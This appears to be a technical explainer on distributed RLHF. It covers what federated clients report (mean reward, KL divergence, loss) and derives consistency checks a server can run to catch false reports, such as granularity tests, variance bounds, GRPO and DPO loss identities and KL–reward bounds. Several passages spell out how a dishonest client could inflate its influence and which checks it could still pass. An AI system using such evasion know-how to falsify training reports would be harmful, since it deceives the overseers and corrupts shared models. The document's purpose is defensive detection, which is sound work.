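# Checking reported reward, KL divergence and loss against one another in distributed RLHF

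## What do clients report in distributed RLHF, and what can the server see?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

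In distributed RLHF, several participants, called clients, do part of the work on their own machines. They often do this for privacy, since a hospital or a software firm may hold prompts and feedback that it cannot share. A central server combines what the clients send. In some arrangements the server sees every response. In others it sees no text, only each client's model update and a few summary numbers, such as the mean reward or the loss. These numbers are mathematically related to one another and to how far the model has moved from its starting point. Some combinations cannot come from a real training run and others would be surprising, so the server can check the numbers against one another even when it cannot see the data.

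### The reward, the KL penalty and the objective

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's online RLHF course presents as the backbone of the field. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

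A score difference of 1 thus corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change these predictions, so a mean reward of 4.2 means little without the starting model's mean on the same prompts. The difference between the two means is the reward gain. For tasks with definite right and wrong answers, such as mathematics or programming, developers often replace the learned model with an automatic checker that gives 1 or 0. In both cases the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people want.

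Training hard against a stand-in tends to go wrong. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, lists what this looks like in practice: mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a badly wrong answer, repeated text, sudden switches of language. The usual precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from where it started. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the model in training is the policy, π, and the frozen starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them:

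KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π.

To estimate the KL divergence, the trainer samples many responses from the trained policy. For each response, it sums the token log-probabilities under the trained policy and under the reference policy, then subtracts the second sum from the first. The average of these differences is the estimate, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each half the time while the trained policy gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

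Training maximises the expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy according to reward,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, substituting this into the objective turns J(π) into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative. So the best policy is π* itself. In the two-response example, take β = 0.1 and let the first response score 0.22 more than the second. The exponential factor is then about 9, and the optimal policy is exactly the 90/10 split. The mean reward rises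 by 0.088, the penalty takes back 0.037, and the net improvement is 0.051. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the formula already ties a reward gain to a definite amount of movement.

### GRPO and DPO

Two training methods recur in what follows. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in their 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and grades each one against the others. The advantage of response i is

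A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct responses more probable and those in wrong responses less probable, with a limit on how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The standard deviation of the rewards therefore indicates how much a client still has to learn from its prompts, which is why one of the systems below has clients report it.

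*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models, points out that GRPO adds the KL divergence to the loss, while other methods subtract it from the reward. Under the older practice of subtracting it, "mean reward" could refer to the score before or after the penalty, and the server has to know which before comparing it with any other number.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves with an ordinary classification loss. The trick is to read the formula for π* backwards. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula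 takes the difference. What remains is a loss in terms of the two policies alone:

loss = −log of 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x) − log π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])),

where A is the response the person preferred. A DPO client need not sample any responses or score them, so the number it naturally has to report is a loss.

### Who holds what in four published systems

In federated learning, clients keep their training data and share only quantities derived from it. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server sends out the current model, each client trains it for a few steps on local data, and the server averages the results, usually weighting each client by how much data it has. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider area, describes a client's upload as a set of typed blocks, such as one for the policy and one for the reward, any of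 which may be empty. Nothing else may leave the client. This description allows many designs for RLHF, and published systems differ widely in what their clients upload.

Of the four methods considered here, the server sees the least in *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Each client collects its own human feedback and adds it to a local reward, so two clients may be maximising different rewards. After a few local steps, each client sends the server the change in its model's parameters, and the server averages these changes with equal weight. In the algorithm, clients do not upload their reward, loss or KL divergence.

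In *Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), each client trains with GRPO on private prompts and returns a compressed model update along with the mean and standard deviation of its rewards. In the main experiment, five clients train a three-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for twelve rounds, with each client assigned one difficulty level.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) moves the training to the server. It trains a model to answer opinion-survey questions in a way that suits several groups at once, such as the populations of different countries. The server holds the policy, generates the responses and sends them to the groups. Each group scores them with a local predictor of its members' preferences and sends back one reward between 0 and 1 per response. The server then applies the KL penalty itself and updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO),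 which is older than GRPO and needs an additional network to estimate expected reward.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with help from unvetted outside contributors. The system distributes the computation and keeps no data secret. The contributors' machines download the current weights, generate responses to prompts selected by a fixed seed, score the responses with the checkers, and return both. Validators examine the submissions before trusted machines train on them.

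| System | Prompts | Responses | Rewards | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRLHF | No | No | No | Yes: global model and each client's update |
| Fed-GRPO | No | No | Reported mean and standard deviation only | Yes: global model and each client's update, possibly with parts dropped |
| APPA | Yes | Yes, the server generates them | Yes: one per response from each group | Yes: the server trains the policy |
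| INTELLECT-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes: one per response, computed by the worker | Yes: trusted machines train the policy |

The last column hardly varies because in all four systems the server has the policy or can reconstruct it, so it could run that policy on its own prompts and measure a KL divergence there. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates, would prevent the server from doing this for individual clients. In FedRLHF and Fed-GRPO, the server cannot measure anything on the client's prompts, which are the ones a reported reward describes. In APPA and INTELLECT-2, the server can get the text and both sets of probabilities, so it can compute the divergence itself, but the score remains in doubt.

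None of the systems in the table has clients send mean reward, KL divergence and loss together. Guo and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their experiments, and their clients report no divergence. Reporting all three numbers would be technically easy, since a client that trains with a KL penalty already computes them, but it would be an extension of current designs.

### What a false number changes

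If the server only put these numbers on a dashboard, a false one would do limited harm. Several recent designs act on them. In Fed-GRPO the weight of client k in the average is

w_k = σ_k / (σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_K),

where σ_k is the standard deviation that client k reports. With five clients and equal deviations, each has a weight of 20%. If one of them doubles its reported figure and changes nothing else, its weight becomes 2/(2 + 4), or 33.3%, and the others drop to 16.7% each. More generally a client with weight w moves to 2w/(1 + w), so a small client comes close to doubling its influence. Multiplying the report by four would give the client half of the total, and Guo and colleagues observed honest deviations that differed by up to that factor within a single round. The same number also sets how much of its update a client may transmit when bandwidth is short.

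The reported mean reaches further, into the training of the other clients. The Fed-GRPO server averages the means, computes their spread, and broadcasts both. Each client then multiplies the weight of a prompt by

1 + λ tanh[(global mean − the prompt's mean reward) / spread],

with λ = 0.5 in the experiments, which shifts effort toward prompts on which the client lags behind the average. Suppose the honest means are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A prompt that a client solves half the time gets a factor of exactly 1. Now the weakest client reports 0.8 instead of 0.3. The global mean rises to 0.6, the spread happens to stay at 0.16, and the factor for that prompt goes to 1.28 at every other client, before each client rescales its weights. Nobody has touched those clients' data or their code.

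Systems like this can improve accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' tests, weighting by reported deviation raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 37.1% to 38.0%, and the calibration by reported means raised it to 39.1%. But the experiments included no lying clients, so they measured the gain only when the reports were true.

Whether a client gains by overstating or understating its rewards depends on how the server uses them. In *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate system despite the name, clients upload a model and a mean reward, and the server weights each client by its improvement over a moving average of its own earlier reports. Constant exaggeration gains a client extra weight only until the average catches up. To keep the advantage, it would have to report ever higher rewards, which it could not keep doing with a checker that gives at most 1. In APPA,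 a group gains by understating its rewards. To help groups that the model serves badly, the server multiplies a group's rewards by a coefficient that grows as the group's past rewards shrink. If five groups each have past rewards averaging 0.7, each has a coefficient of 0.20. If one group then subtracts 0.1 from every reward it reports, its coefficient rises to 0.40 once the moving average has adjusted, and its ranking of the responses stays the same. A server that checks only for suspiciously high rewards would miss this. The server uses these coefficients only while the groups' rewards differ noticeably, which covers most of training.

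Such rules also use reported losses. The clearest example, *FedMHAR* (Dey, Sen and Mallick, 2026), recognises physical exercises from wearable sensors and does not involve language. Each client reports its validation accuracy, its training loss and the size of its gradients. The server smooths the first two over rounds and passes all three, with the client's share of the data, to a small network. The client's trust score combines the network's output with a fixed formula that favours high reported accuracy. Trust makes up 85% of a client's weight in the average, and its share of the data makes up the other 15%. The server also sends the score back, and a trusted client then trains with a higher learning rate and a weaker pull toward the shared model. A client that overstates its accuracy therefore gets more weight and is freer to drift from the shared model, though the smoothing means it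 has to keep overstating it for several rounds to get the full benefit.

Honest clients can also report false numbers if they misread a definition. The "standard deviation of the rewards" could mean the spread within each prompt's group of responses, averaged over prompts, or the spread over all responses together. For a client that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, the first is 0 and the second is 0.5. If the first is intended and the client computes the second by mistake, it would get a large weight instead of none.

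### Consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether two or more numbers in a report satisfy a relation that should hold between them. INTELLECT-2's validators, among other steps, require every reported reward and advantage to lie within preset bounds. This is sensible, but it tests each number separately, so it can miss a false report in which each number is ordinary by itself.

The relations between reported metrics are either hard constraints or empirical patterns. A hard constraint follows from definitions or a theorem. For example, if the KL divergence is exactly zero, the policy and the reference policy give every response the same probability, so their expected rewards on the same prompts must be equal. If a client reports zero divergence and a gain of 0.1 in expected reward, either the client has made an error or the server has assumed something false, such as that both numbers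 describe the same version of the model. Averages over a finite sample of responses also vary by chance, which the check must allow for. An empirical relation is a pattern seen in past runs. Guo and colleagues found that clients with a higher reward deviation change more of their model's parameters, in a setting where local training leaves over 96% of parameters unchanged on average. A client that reports a high deviation but sends an unusually sparse update would not fit this pattern. It might be lying about the deviation, but it might also have used a lower learning rate, and the pattern comes from one model and one dataset.

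Reward and KL divergence are the natural pair to check against each other, because a policy can raise its expected reward on fixed prompts only by changing its distribution over responses, and KL divergence measures that change. A targeted search found no published system or experiment that compares the two reported values to catch false reports.

The closest published work uses only the loss. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks each client's reported loss from round to round and reduces a client's weight for several rounds when its trend departs from the expected pattern. In its experiment, all clients behave steadily during a warm-up period, then a malicious client begins to manipulate its loss, and abrupt spikes appear. The paper concludes that monitoring loss dynamics is sufficient to detect malicious behaviour, but the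 spikes show only that the method detects a client that reports honestly at first and then abruptly starts lying. A client that slightly altered its reported loss from the first round onward would have a smooth trend, and a test that uses only the loss has no other value to check it against.

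## Which arithmetic relations must the reported numbers satisfy?

Some relations between a client's reported numbers follow from how the client computes them. They hold whether training goes well or badly, so a server can check them without knowing how rewards and losses usually behave. The server does need to know how many responses the client scored, which rewards were possible, and how the client's software computed the averages. If it guesses any of these wrong, an honest report can look impossible.

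### Possible values of the mean reward

If a checker scores each response 1 or 0, the mean reward over N responses is the number of passes divided by N, so it must be a multiple of 1/N. With N = 256, 187 passes give 0.7305 and 188 give 0.7344. If a client reports 0.7310, the value is either wrong or an average over a different number of responses.

Psychologists know this as the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed it in 2016 for published averages of whole-number data, such as questionnaire answers. Of the 71 psychology papers they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible value. A misstated sample size, a typing error or fraud can each produce an impossible mean, and the test does not show which occurred.

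In RLHF the test would catch a client that tampers with a finished average. For example, multiplying 187/256 by 1.1 gives 0.8035, which falls between the consecutive possible averages 205/256 (0.8008) and 206/256 (0.8047). But the test would not catch a client that adds 20 to its count of passes before dividing by 256.

The test also weakens as N grows. A four-decimal report can take 10,001 values from 0 to 1, and N = 256 allows 257 of them, so an invented number has about a 2.6% chance of passing. In the Fed-GRPO experiments of Guo and colleagues, clients draw eight responses to each of 64 prompts in each of five local steps, which makes 2,560 rewards per round. About a quarter of four-decimal values are then possible, as are all three-decimal values. A server that uses the test should therefore request unrounded means. Partial credit makes the grid of possible means finer, and there is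 no useful grid for a learned reward model, whose scores can be any real number.

### Mean and standard deviation

If nearly all responses pass, the rewards cannot vary much. To make this precise, suppose every reward r lies between m and M. Then (M − r)(r − m) is never negative. Multiplying out and averaging over all the rewards gives

(M + m) × mean − Mm − (mean of r²) ≥ 0.

The variance is the mean of r² minus the square of the mean, so

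variance ≤ (M − mean)(mean − m).

This is the Bhatia–Davis inequality. It becomes an equality when every reward is either the minimum or the maximum possible value, as pass/fail rewards always are. If passes score 1, failures score 0 and 90% of responses pass, the reward variance over all responses is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.30.

For pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation over the whole batch adds no information to the mean, but the average of the standard deviations within each prompt's group does. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, which Guo and colleagues used for their experiments, has logged both statistics under the name "reward_std". A 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines it as the average within groups, while the current page, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, defines it over the full batch. Honest clients running different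 versions can therefore report different statistics under the same name.

Guo and colleagues describe their deviation as averaged over all prompts, although their algorithm specifies only that the client computes it "over the round". The fourfold differences they observed between clients make it more likely that they computed the deviation within each prompt and then averaged, rather than over the full batch. A full-batch deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so a client with a quarter of another's would have at most 0.125, which requires a pass rate above 98% or below 2%. Neither is likely for a model that starts at 47% on a test of similar problems.

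The cap of 0.30 also applies to the average within prompts. If the pass rate on prompt j is p_j, the standard deviation for that prompt is √(p_j(1 − p_j)). Plotted against p, this is a half-circle, which is concave: the average height of several points on it never exceeds the height at their average position. Hence

average of √(p_j(1 − p_j)) ≤ √(p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the overall pass rate. For example, if half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.8 and the other half have a pass rate of 1, the overall rate is 0.90 but the average deviation is only 0.20. The argument treats every group alike, so it doesn't matter that the model changes during the round.

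Some software uses the sample formula, which divides by seven instead of eight in a group of eight responses. This multiplies every standard deviation by √(8/7) and raises the cap to 0.32. Groups of eight allow only nine pass rates, from 0/8 to 8/8, which lowers the cap. With a mean of 0.90, the average deviation is largest when 80% of the prompts have seven passes and the rest have eight. That maximum is 0.265, or 0.283 with the sample formula.

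For Fed-GRPO's two reported statistics, this inequality limits the most obvious way to gain influence, exaggerating the deviation. A client with a mean of 0.90 and an honest deviation of 0.20 cannot double the deviation to 0.40 without being detectable. Under the sample formula, it would also have to report a mean of 0.82 or less, and the server would then pass a lower global mean on to the other clients. But a client with a mean of 0.50 could double the same deviation and remain consistent, because its limit is 0.53. The inequality is tight only for clients whose prompts are nearly all easy or nearly all hard, such as one with a mean of 0.05, where the limit is 0.14.

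The fraction of responses whose group has no spread in reward, which TRL also logs, would close much of the gap in the middle. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a library for training diffusion models, lists a similar fraction alongside the average standard deviation within groups. If a group of eight pass/fail rewards has any spread, its sample standard deviation is between 0.354 (one response differs from the other seven) and 0.535 (four pass and four fail). If 60% of a client's groups have no spread, its average standard deviation must therefore lie between 0.4 × 0.354 = 0.14 and 0.4 × 0.535 = 0.21. To report 0.40, the client would have to claim that at most a quarter of its groups have no spread. It could do so, but it would then have to keep three false or adjusted numbers consistent.

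### GRPO loss and KL divergence

People who know supervised learning expect a loss to measure how badly the model is doing and to fall as it improves. The GRPO loss behaves differently, and under the right conditions its value has nothing to do with reward. In its original form, the loss for a group of G responses is

loss = −(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t [ρ_it A_i − β k_it].

Here T_i is the number of tokens in response i and A_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ_it compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the client sampled it, and k_it estimates the KL divergence at that token. (The full formula also clips the ratio, which makes no difference while the ratio is 1.)

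At the first update on fresh responses, the policy has not changed since it produced them, so every ratio equals 1. All tokens in a response share one advantage, and their average is simply A_i. The advantages in a group add up to zero because GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward. The whole advantage term therefore vanishes, leaving

loss = β × KL estimate.

The model still learns because training follows the gradient of the loss, and the advantage term has a nonzero gradient even where its value is zero.

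A user alarmed by this started the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. Another member checked the log. The final KL estimate was 0.000551 and β was 0.04, so their product was 0.0000221, and the reported final loss was 0.0000217. The match is a little closer than one should expect, since TRL's final loss averages over the whole run, during which the KL estimate rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. The intermediate logs showed a loss of 0.0, probably from rounding. A server would need more decimals to apply the check.

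The KL estimate here is in nats per token. A value of 0.00055 looks negligible, but over a response of 1,000 tokens it comes to about 0.55 nats. The library uses the estimator

k = q − ln q − 1,

where q is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. This expression is never negative. A client that uses it and reports a negative KL estimate has made an error, and so has one that reports a negative loss at the first update.

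A client that invented a typical-looking loss curve, falling from 1.2 to 0.3, would fail this check badly, because the loss in an honest run of this kind is tiny and tends to grow as the model moves away from its starting point. In Fed-GRPO, where β is zero, the loss would carry no information. Guo and colleagues print the formula with averaging within each response, and their algorithm generates new responses at every local step, so under that formula every honest client has a loss of exactly zero.

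The conditions matter, though, and many current setups do not meet them.

**Repeated updates.** To save computation, a client may update the model several times on the same responses. From the second update onward, the ratios differ from 1. In the earlier group with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If the first update makes the tokens of the correct responses 10% more probable and those of the wrong ones 5% less probable, the advantage term becomes −0.065. Its magnitude would be more than 3,000 times that of a KL term of 0.00002.

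A weaker relation survives, because of clipping. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a client gets no further credit for raising a good token's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad token's ratio below 0.8. The advantage term therefore cannot fall below −0.2 times the average absolute advantage. That average is at most 1, since the advantages have a standard deviation of 1. So

loss ≥ β × KL estimate − ε,

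and a reported loss of −0.5 is impossible with this form of averaging. No upper limit exists, because clipping does not cap the loss from a bad response that has become more probable.

**Token-level averaging.** The original formula averages within each response and then across responses. Many developers now average over all tokens in the group at once, so a long response counts for more. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) sets out the two rules side by side. Part of the motivation came from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which found that the original GRPO objective artificially lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Under token-level averaging the advantages no longer cancel unless length and advantage happen to be unrelated. Suppose the two correct responses have 100 tokens each and the six wrong ones have 200. The advantage term of the loss is then

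−(200 × 1.73 − 1,200 × 0.58)/1,400 ≈ 0.25,

about ten thousand times the KL term in the forum example. If the correct responses are the long ones, the result is about −0.35.

The current TRL defaults are token-level averaging, one update per batch of responses, and β = 0. With these settings, a client's loss reflects how response length relates to success, and the library does not log a KL divergence. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) also computes the mean and standard deviation over tokens, so the advantages again sum to zero over all tokens in the group. This would restore the identity if the KL penalty were also averaged over tokens.

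Losses also can't be compared between clients that use different averaging rules. Lambert works through a batch in which the loss depends on the rule even though the model stays the same. The batch has a five-token response whose token losses add up to 14 and a ten-token response whose token losses add up to 19. Averaging by response gives 2.35, averaging by token gives 2.2, and dividing each total by a fixed length of ten and then averaging the results gives 1.65.

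Other software differences can also affect the reported loss. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* writes a simpler policy-gradient loss that uses log-probabilities where GRPO uses ratios. For two responses with advantages of 1 and −1 and log-probabilities of −50 and −80, that loss is −15. Even with the standard formula, the ratios may differ from 1 at the first update. According to a warning in PyTorch's GRPO code, switching the model between training and evaluation modes disturbs the ratios, because features such as dropout then change the probabilities. Clients that generate text with a separate, faster program have a similar problem, and TRL multiplies in a correction for it by default. PyTorch's code returns the policy objective, the KL term and any entropy term separately. A server that received these components could check the KL term against β regardless of the other terms.

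### Losses on preference pairs

The DPO loss measures how well the policy ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. Before the first update, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or 0.693. A client that reports 0.52 at this point either did not start from the reference policy or uses another loss. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers several losses, including a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which starts at 1.

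The margin of a pair is β times the difference between its two log-ratios, with the preferred response first. In terms of the margin z, the standard loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)). This curve is convex, so the average loss over many pairs is at least the loss at the average margin:

mean loss ≥ ln(1 + exp(−mean margin)).

With a mean margin of 1.0, the mean loss must be at least 0.313, so a reported loss of 0.25 cannot be correct. A loss of 0.60 is possible, but it would mean that the margins vary a lot and that some pairs are ranked badly wrong.

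The loss also limits how many pairs the model can rank wrongly. A pair with a zero or negative margin has a loss of at least ln 2, and no pair has a loss below zero, so

misranked share ≤ mean loss / ln 2.

At a mean loss of 0.20, at most 29% of pairs can be misranked. If a client reports this loss and an accuracy of 65%, the two numbers are inconsistent, because 35% of its pairs would be misranked. High accuracy does not guarantee a low loss, because a model can rank every pair correctly by tiny margins and still have a loss just under 0.693. Ties count as misranked here, which matches Hugging Face's definition of accuracy, where the preferred response must score strictly higher. At the start of training every pair is a tie, so an accuracy of 0% with a loss of 0.693 is correct.

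An honest client running standard software can fail the margin test, so a failure doesn't prove that the client lied. For example, a log in the *dpo guide* from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to a training service, reports a loss of 0.683825 and a margin of 0.002147. With that margin, the loss should be at least 0.692074. The same log gives average rewards of 0.053621 for the preferred responses and 0.032152 for the rejected ones. The difference is 0.021469, ten times the reported margin, which is what would happen if the code multiplied by a β of 0.1 one time too many. With the larger margin, the lower limit on the loss is 0.682470, and the reported loss passes.

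Clients that train a reward model together would report the same kind of loss, with the difference between two scores as the margin. Both inequalities carry over, but the starting value of ln 2 does so only if the new model gives all responses the same score. Hugging Face describes an optional extra term that keeps scores centred on zero, and an older Hugging Face page describes a required margin, which requires a larger score difference for some pairs. As long as the required margin is not negative, both options can only increase the loss, so the inequalities still hold but are less tight.

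### Reward before and after the KL penalty

Where the client subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, three of its averages must satisfy

mean penalised reward = mean raw reward − β × mean KL divergence.

The penalised reward is the raw reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a raw reward of 2.40, a divergence of 8 nats per response and a β of 0.05 give a penalised reward of 2.00. This holds exactly for any batch, without sampling error, provided that all three reported numbers describe the same responses and use the same KL estimate. Checking it exposes a client that raises its reported raw reward to 3.00 but leaves the penalised reward at 2.00, though the client can avoid detection by also raising the penalised reward to 2.60.

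TRL's PPO trainer logs every quantity needed for the check, but descriptions of the log differ on the sign of the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* defines the "non-score reward" as β times the divergence and subtracts it from the score. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) describes the same quantity as negative and adds it, and an older Hugging Face page also negates the penalty. Either convention gives 2.00 when a server applies it correctly, but mixing them adds the penalty to the score instead of subtracting it, which gives 2.80.

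Confusing per-token with per-response divergence causes a larger error. The KL penalty uses the divergence summed over all tokens in a response. Suppose the mean raw reward is 2.40, the KL coefficient is 0.05, and responses average 200 tokens. If the client reports 0.04 nats per token and the server treats this as the response total, the server will compute a penalised reward of 2.398 instead of the correct 2.00. TRL can also deduct a fixed amount from the reward of each response that lacks an end-of-sequence token. If the deduction is 1.0 and 10% of responses are unfinished, it lowers the mean raw reward by 0.10.

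If β changes during a round, the average penalty may not equal the average β times the average divergence. Suppose β is 0.02 and the divergence is 10 nats for half the round, and β is 0.10 and the divergence is 2 nats for the other half. The average penalty is 0.20, but the product of the averages is 0.36. The client should therefore report the average penalty itself.

Standard GRPO has no penalised reward to report because the KL penalty is in the loss. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* describes a related method that compares each response with the average of the others and includes the penalty in the reward. The nano-verl documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes a switch that moves the penalty between the loss and the reward. The server needs the client's setting to choose between this relation and the one for the GRPO loss.

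### Conditions for each relation

A server can more easily prescribe the software and its settings before training than work them out from the reports afterwards.

| Relation | Assumptions | Reporting choices the server must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward is a multiple of 1/N | Rewards are 0 or 1, and every response counts equally | N, rounding, and any responses left out |
| Variance ≤ (M − mean)(mean − m) | All rewards lie between m and M, and both statistics describe the same responses | Deviation within prompts or over the full batch, sample formula or not, group size |
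| GRPO loss = β × KL estimate | First update on fresh responses, advantages centred within each group, averaging by response, no extra terms | β, averaging rule, KL estimator and its units |
| GRPO loss ≥ β × KL estimate − ε | Averaging by response, advantages scaled to a standard deviation of 1, equal clipping on both sides, no extra terms | β, ε, and the update at which the client recorded the loss |
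| Starting DPO loss = ln 2 | Policy equals reference policy, dropout off, standard loss | Loss type, and whether the first logged value precedes the first update |
| Mean pairwise loss ≥ ln(1 + exp(−mean margin)) | Standard loss, same pairs for both numbers | Scaling of the margin |
| Misranked share ≤ mean pairwise loss / ln 2 | Standard loss, same pairs for both numbers | Treatment of ties |
| Penalised reward = raw reward − β × KL divergence | Same responses and same KL estimate throughout, constant β | Sign, divergence per token or per response, other deductions |

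## How much reward can a given KL divergence account for?

Reward gain and KL divergence constrain each other whatever software the client runs, whereas the arithmetic relations depend on how that software computes its averages. If the reference policy rarely produces a response that scores far above its average reward, a large gain requires a large divergence. A server that knows the distribution of the reference policy's rewards can therefore compute the smallest divergence that could account for a claimed gain.

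### The square-root bound

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the bound from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Write E_π for an average over the trained policy's responses and E_ref for an average over the reference policy's. For any function h of the response,

E_π[h] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ log E_ref[exp(h)].

The left side is the RLHF training objective with reward h and a KL coefficient of 1. Its maximum over all policies is log Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(h)], so the left side cannot exceed the right side.

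Now fix one prompt, let m be the reference policy's mean reward on it, and choose h = λ(r − m) for some positive number λ. The left side becomes λ times the reward gain, minus the divergence. Rearranging gives

gain ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) log E_ref[exp(λ(r − m))].

The last term depends only on the reference policy's rewards, and it is small if they rarely rise far above their mean. To put a number on "rarely", call the reward sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every real λ,

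E_ref[exp(λ(r − m))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ the two sides are equal, so the condition says roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under that normal distribution. With this condition the bound becomes KL/λ + λσ²/2. It holds for every positive λ and is tightest at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal. The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

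A client reports averages over many prompts, so the bound has to survive averaging. Let prompt x have divergence KL(x) and parameter σ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares:

average gain ≤ average of σ(x)√(2 KL(x)) ≤ √(average σ(x)²) × √(2 × average KL(x)).

The same bound therefore applies to the reported averages, with the root mean square of σ(x) in place of σ. It becomes looser if training has moved the policy on only some of the prompts. Suppose σ is 1 on each of two prompts, and the divergences are 8 nats and 0. The gains are then at most 4 and 0, or 2 on average, but the bound computed from the average divergence of 4 nats is 2.83.

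To use the bound as a check, the server solves it for the divergence:

KL ≥ gain² / (2σ²).

With σ = 1, a gain of 3 needs a divergence of at least 4.5 nats. If a client reports a gain of 3 and a divergence of 2 nats, the report fails the check, because 2 nats can account for a gain of at most 2. The divergence is the total per response, not the per-token figure that some software logs. The server must also allow for measurement error in both numbers.

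The check can rule out a high gain at a low divergence, but it can't rule out a small gain at a high one. For example, switching from British to American spelling may move a policy several nats without changing its reward. Real training also gains less reward than its divergence allows. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely. Even in the best runs from an extensive search over settings, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the theoretical maximum at every divergence tested.

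This slack protects honest clients from false alarms, but it also lets a dishonest client exaggerate its gain. If σ is 1 and a client has actually gained 1 with a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, it can report any gain up to 3 and pass.

### Pass/fail rewards

When rewards are 1 or 0, the server can use a sharper bound that needs no σ. It rests on the data-processing inequality: if someone applies the same function to samples from two distributions, the KL divergence between the results is no larger than the divergence between the originals. Here the function replaces each response with its pass or fail. If the reference policy passes at rate q and the trained policy at rate p, then

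KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Raising the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln 0.25, or 0.83 nats. A policy that made every correct response four times as probable and every wrong one a quarter as probable would have exactly this divergence, so no higher minimum follows from the two pass rates alone.

The formula also covers partial credit. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016), a paper on choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, proves the same inequality for the means of any quantity between 0 and 1. It therefore applies to APPA, where groups can gain influence by understating their rewards. But very little divergence is enough to explain a small distortion. If a group began subtracting 0.1 from its rewards halfway through training, as little as 0.02 nats could account for the apparent fall.

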